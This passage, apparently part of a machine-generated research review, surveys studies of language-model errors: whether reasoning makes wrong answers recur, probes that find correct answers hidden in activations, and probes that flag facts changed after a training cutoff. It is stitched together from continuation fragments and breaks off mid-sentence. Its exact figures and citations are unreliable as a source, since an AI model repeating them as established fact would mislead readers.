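In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model reasoned. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024, although the comparisons aren't fully independent because they involve only two models. Models also get fewer problems wrong when they reason, and those problems may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that produced at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median of 0.124.

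But reasoning also removed many errors. The average share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems without reasoning and on 25 with it. Multiplying these counts by the averages in the table gives about 44 expected matches between two wrong answers without reasoning and 13 with it. A user would therefore see fewer repeated errors with reasoning, but any given error would be more likely to recur.

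Reasoning makes agreement between samples a slightly worse guide to correctness. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. Giving more weight to confident answers did not significantly improve on a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set.

Nobody has shown that reasoning corrects trivia errors in the same way. A model can check a calculation by doing it again, but it has much less to check a recalled date or name against. Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the false beliefs they had taught models, which suggests that reasoning may do little to correct errors of recall.

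### Is the correct answer still in the model?

A model that always gives the wrong answer may still have learned the right one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for signs of this in early models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then used a probe trained to detect errors to select the most credible of the 30 answers.

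A model counted as consistently incorrect on a question if it gave the same wrong answer in at least half of 30 samples, a much looser standard than unanimity. When the correct answer appeared at least once, the probe chose it often enough to improve accuracy substantially for Mistral 7B Instruct. The probe couldn't choose a correct answer that never appeared, so the experiment can't show whether a model has hidden knowledge behind the most stable errors.

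Orgad and colleagues separately considered questions on which the model gave the correct answer and a wrong one about equally often, at least five times each. The probe also improved accuracy substantially on these questions, but this is less surprising because the model already gave the correct answer regularly. The largest gains in the experiment were 30 to 40 percentage points.

Across four models, a probe on the activations only weakly predicted which questions would get consistently incorrect answers (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67) or competing answers (0.61 to 0.68). It was much better at predicting which questions would get many different answers (0.84 to 0.90).

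*Inside-Out* (2025) addresses the case in which the correct answer never appears. It measures knowledge by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, which can include answers the model didn't write. In some extreme cases, the model's internal ranking put the correct answer above all the wrong ones, although the model practically never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge the model has. However, recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it, so a high ranking doesn't mean that a better prompt would get the model to produce the answer.

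A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it knows the correct one. *HACK* (2025) examined errors on questions whose correct answers the models knew. The models made 9 to 43 percent of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. This may be compatible with the idea that a probe can find the correct answer, because the tasks differ. Orgad and colleagues compared several answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues judged single answers to different questions. A probe might choose well among 30 answers by detecting which one is most strongly linked to the question, without any general signal for truth.

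### A probe for facts that have changed

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations indicate that its answer may be out of date because the fact changed after its training cutoff. They used 3,511 questions based on dated Wikidata records, mostly about simple facts such as who headed a government in a given year. A fact counted as changed if the person who held the post that year had taken it after the model's cutoff.

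The year in a question can reveal whether the answer changed after the model's training cutoff. With a 2023 cutoff, a question about 2025 often involves such a change, but one about 2016 can't. Elbadry and colleagues therefore based their main results on questions about years at least one year after the cutoff. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts left out of its training, across six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

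The existing methods, however, were designed to detect wrong answers, including those about facts that haven't changed since the model's cutoff. Each model named a former office-holder in 130 to 545 cases where the correct holder had taken office before its cutoff. A detector that flagged these answers would correctly identify an error but would be marked wrong for predicting a change. When the team trained one of the existing probe designs to predict changes instead, its average AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

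In these results, a model's uncertainty was a poor guide to whether its answer was outdated. An entropy-based filter missed 55 percent of outdated answers on average, and the models were more confident in 31 percent of them than in a typical correct answer. On average, the models were less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones, with an entropy of 1.99 compared with 1.12, although Elbadry and colleagues describe the outdated answers as perfectly self-consistent.

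### Identical questions, different cutoffs

A probe might react to the wording of a question rather than to anything the model has learned. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models with different cutoffs identical questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score 97.5 to 99.8 percent of the time.

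Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the probe reads each model's own state of knowledge. The questions were the same for every model, but the team trained a separate probe for each, with labels based on that model's cutoff. Llama 2's cutoff is September 2022, so many questions about 2023 count as changed. Qwen2.5's is June 2024, so none of them do. Two probes that had learned only these dates would score the same question about 2023 differently. The main results are better evidence against this explanation because they exclude questions about years up to the cutoff. Even in those results, a later year allows more time for the answer to change.

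A model can't have learned about an event that is absent from its training data, but it may have learned facts that suggest the event is likely. If a prime minister had served for ten years, or an election was due soon after the cutoff, someone else probably holds the office by now. Some offices also change hands more often than others. A probe that combined such clues would be forecasting that the officeholder had changed.

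When Elbadry and colleagues strengthened the direction that the probe is meant to detect, the model's outdated answer became less likely, while the current holder's name became more likely or stayed about the same. Strengthening it had similar effects on many correct and invented answers, so they think the direction represents competition between possible office-holders more than outdatedness itself. An office with many known holders would produce more competition and would also be more likely to have changed hands since training. Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and few from the other models, so the models seem to make little use of it.

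The probe may also detect how recently the model learned something, because *Fresh in memory* found that activations carry a trace of training order. If a model last learned about an office early in training, what it learned may be more likely to be out of date. Nobody has tested whether this contributes to the results for office-holders.

A good forecast may be enough to decide when to search the web. A system can flag its stored answer about a city's mayor for checking without having the new mayor's name. However, the probe requires access to the model's activations and labelled examples of changed facts, and its performance on much larger models is unknown.

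### When the model has learned both answers

Hossain and colleagues had much less success with a probe for conflicts between two stored answers. The probe's AUROC on offices left out of training was between 0.47 and 0.66, and at one threshold it detected only 3 to 23 percent of the conflicts.

Elbadry and colleagues predict whether a fact changed after the cutoff, while Hossain and colleagues predict whether a model has learned both names and prefers the older one. The second is harder to predict from the office and the date because it depends on how strongly a particular model has learned each name. Hossain and colleagues' questions also didn't mention a year, which would have been an obvious clue, and their probe had few examples to learn from because conflicts made up only 2 to 7 percent of the test questions. A low score on conflicts is therefore compatible with a high score on later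 changes.
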